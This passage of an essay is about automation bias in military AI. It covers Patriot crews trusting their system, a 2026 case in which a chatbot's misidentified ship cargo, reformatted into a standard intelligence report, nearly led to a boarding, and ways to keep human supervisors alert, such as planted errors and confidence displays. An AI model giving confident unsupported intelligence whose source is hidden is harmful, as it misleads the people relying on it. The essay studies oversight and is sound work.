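Some differences between trained crews and laboratory volunteers make crews more likely to catch a bad decision, and others make them less likely. Crews know their weapon, practise together and may have to answer for a wrong attack. But they also work long shifts, obey orders and see the machine succeed day after day. The Patriot crews were professionals, and some of their training had taught them to trust the system.

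Evidence from people with military experience is mixed. The partly military group in the simulated tornado search checked most suggestions, the soldiers at Fort Carson distrusted their robots, and the West Point cadets did better than civilians. None of these studies followed a crew that had used a reliable weapon in combat for months, which is when over-trust is most likely.

Most experiments also let participants check on the system without giving up much. *The Development of Overtrust*, a 2021 study of a cat-feeding robot, used a different design that military testers could borrow. Participants imagined being on holiday while the robot looked after their cat. They could call home to check on it, but would miss a jungle trip if they did. The robot was set to fail after a run of successful feedings. A military version might make an operator stop watching for enemy drones in order to study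 a route.

The civilian experiments are good evidence that people can follow bad advice even when they believe lives are at stake, but their percentages are a poor guide to how any particular crew will behave. For example, Holbrook and colleagues' 58% does not imply that a weapon's operator will catch 42% of its errors.

### A chatbot's report about a Chinese ship

A case from 2026 shows how an error can get past several people in a row, though it involved AI advice rather than an autonomous weapon. In the spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the case for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

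Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* describes an intelligence report, produced with AI, that one source said "almost started a war". A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which officers treated like any other. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely and found the mistake.

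The account comes from unnamed sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command involved responded to CNN. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product.

A human check did prevent the boarding in the end. But in *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust*, the computing lecturer Simon Thorne argues that people had been in the loop throughout and had passed the error along. If four people in a row each had an even chance of noticing the mistake, and judged it independently, at least one would notice it 94% of the time. But readers of an official report do not judge independently, because each has reason to think that somebody earlier has checked it. Hindustan Times does not explain what made officials look again, so it is unclear whether a procedure or luck prevented the boarding.

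The second use of AI may have done more damage than the first. Readers have some reason to doubt a chatbot's answer, but the standard format hid where the answer came from. Thorne wants AI output to carry a clear label, and wants people to check its claims against independent sources before acting on them. The vehicle's operator knows that a machine chose the route, but a commander who receives it in a staff officer's briefing may not.

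According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*, several sources told CNN that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny. That fits poorly with the young West Point cadets' good results, but the cadets were answering a survey, while the analysts were under pressure to produce intelligence faster. Training may not help much if an organisation rewards people for skipping the check.

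### Practising with machine failures

After 2003, the Army added incidents like the two shootdowns to Patriot training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. Hawley says perhaps the most important change was accepting that Patriot can be wrong. Yet he reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still happened in tests of new software, especially when events didn't follow the script. Training had not become much longer, and soldiers still left the job before mastering it.

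Laboratory evidence also suggests that practice with failures reduces over-trust but does not eliminate it. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey found that participants who had seen an automated aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, but still did not check everything they should have.

Airlines train pilots on how automation can fail and encourage them to fly by hand at times. An army could likewise have operators plan some routes themselves. It should also keep changing the failures they practise, because a crew that has rehearsed only false missile tracks may fail to notice when a vehicle classifies a flooded riverbed as a road.

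### Showing the operator when the machine is unsure

An operator could use limited time better if the machine marked its doubtful choices. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested this idea in 2006 with pilots flying a simulator in icy conditions. Pilots who saw a continually updated confidence rating for an automated aid stalled the aircraft less often than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability.

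Suppose the armed vehicle proposes 1,000 routes in open country, 30 of them bad, and marks 100 as doubtful. If 24 of the bad routes are among those 100, an operator who studies only the marked routes can catch as many as 80% of the bad ones while studying a tenth of the total. In a shelled town, 300 of 1,000 routes might be bad. If the vehicle still marks only 100, at least 200 bad routes will look safe, even if every marked route is bad.

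Displaying the machine's confidence helps a supervisor only if that confidence drops when the machine is more likely to be wrong. If Patriot had shown high confidence when it mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile in 2003, the display would not have saved the aircraft. Testers can check this by comparing the machine's stated confidence with its error rate in each kind of condition, including some its developers did not expect.

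### Planting errors after the weapon enters service

Planting errors can keep operators alert as well as test them. If the vehicle chooses well 99% of the time and proposes 20 routes a day, its operator sees a bad one about every five days. Planting one more bad route each day would make them six times as common. Lyell and Coiera's finding about aids of varying accuracy suggests this should reduce automation bias, though it is not direct evidence from weapon crews.

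Planted errors would also let the army keep measuring what share of mistakes an operator catches. If a crew rejected 80 of 100 planted routes over several months, the army could be 95% confident that the crew's true rejection rate for such routes was between about 71% and 87%. If that rate later fell, the army would have a warning before anyone was hurt.

The software would have to cancel a planted route as soon as the operator approved it, and that safeguard would need testing too. Too many false routes could also teach operators to reject good ones, as happened in the simulated tornado search. The army would have to switch the false routes off in a firefight, when it most needs the operator to be alert. The evidence so far supports planting errors more as a way to measure operators than as a cure for over-trust.

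### Making operators give reasons

An operator who has to explain an approval may think harder about it. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared ordinary AI explanations with designs that made people think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing them the machine's. People relied on wrong advice less with those designs than with explanations. They also liked those designs least, which could be a problem if tired soldiers can find a way around them.

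Having the operator answer first is not enough by itself. Holbrook and colleagues' participants answered before the robot spoke and still gave up more than half of their right answers when it disagreed. They had only their memory to check. Requiring a reason is more likely to work if it makes the operator look for new information, such as which occupied building is nearest. Otherwise, an operator can type "route clear" 40 times a day without looking at the map.

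### Giving operators more time

Training cannot enable an operator to check every decision when the checks take more time than the operator has. Suppose each vehicle proposes a new route every ten minutes, and a careful check takes one minute. Six vehicles require 36 minutes of checking an hour, which is demanding but possible. Twelve require 72 minutes, so even a sceptical operator who does nothing else can check at most 83% of the routes.

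Automation could give people more time by sorting information quickly. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) lists extra time for leaders in a crisis among the possible benefits of automation. But an army may use the time saved to handle more targets. It could protect that time by limiting how many vehicles one person supervises and having each vehicle wait in a safe place until the operator answers.

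Waiting for human approval is not always possible. In *Trust in the Machine*, Montgomery (2019), then a US Navy commander, imagines a destroyer under attack in the South China Sea. Its crew has set the Aegis combat system to ask permission before firing. By the time they sound the alarm, missiles flying at three times the speed of sound are less than five seconds away, and the ship is lost. The scenario is fictional, but a missile at that speed does cover about a kilometre every second. Montgomery argues that American policy overrates both human judgement and the time available for it.

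In missile defence, a person has to decide beforehand when and where to switch on automatic fire. The case for deciding beforehand is much weaker for a vehicle choosing between two roads, because the vehicle can usually wait a minute at the junction while somebody finds out whether there are families in a village ahead.
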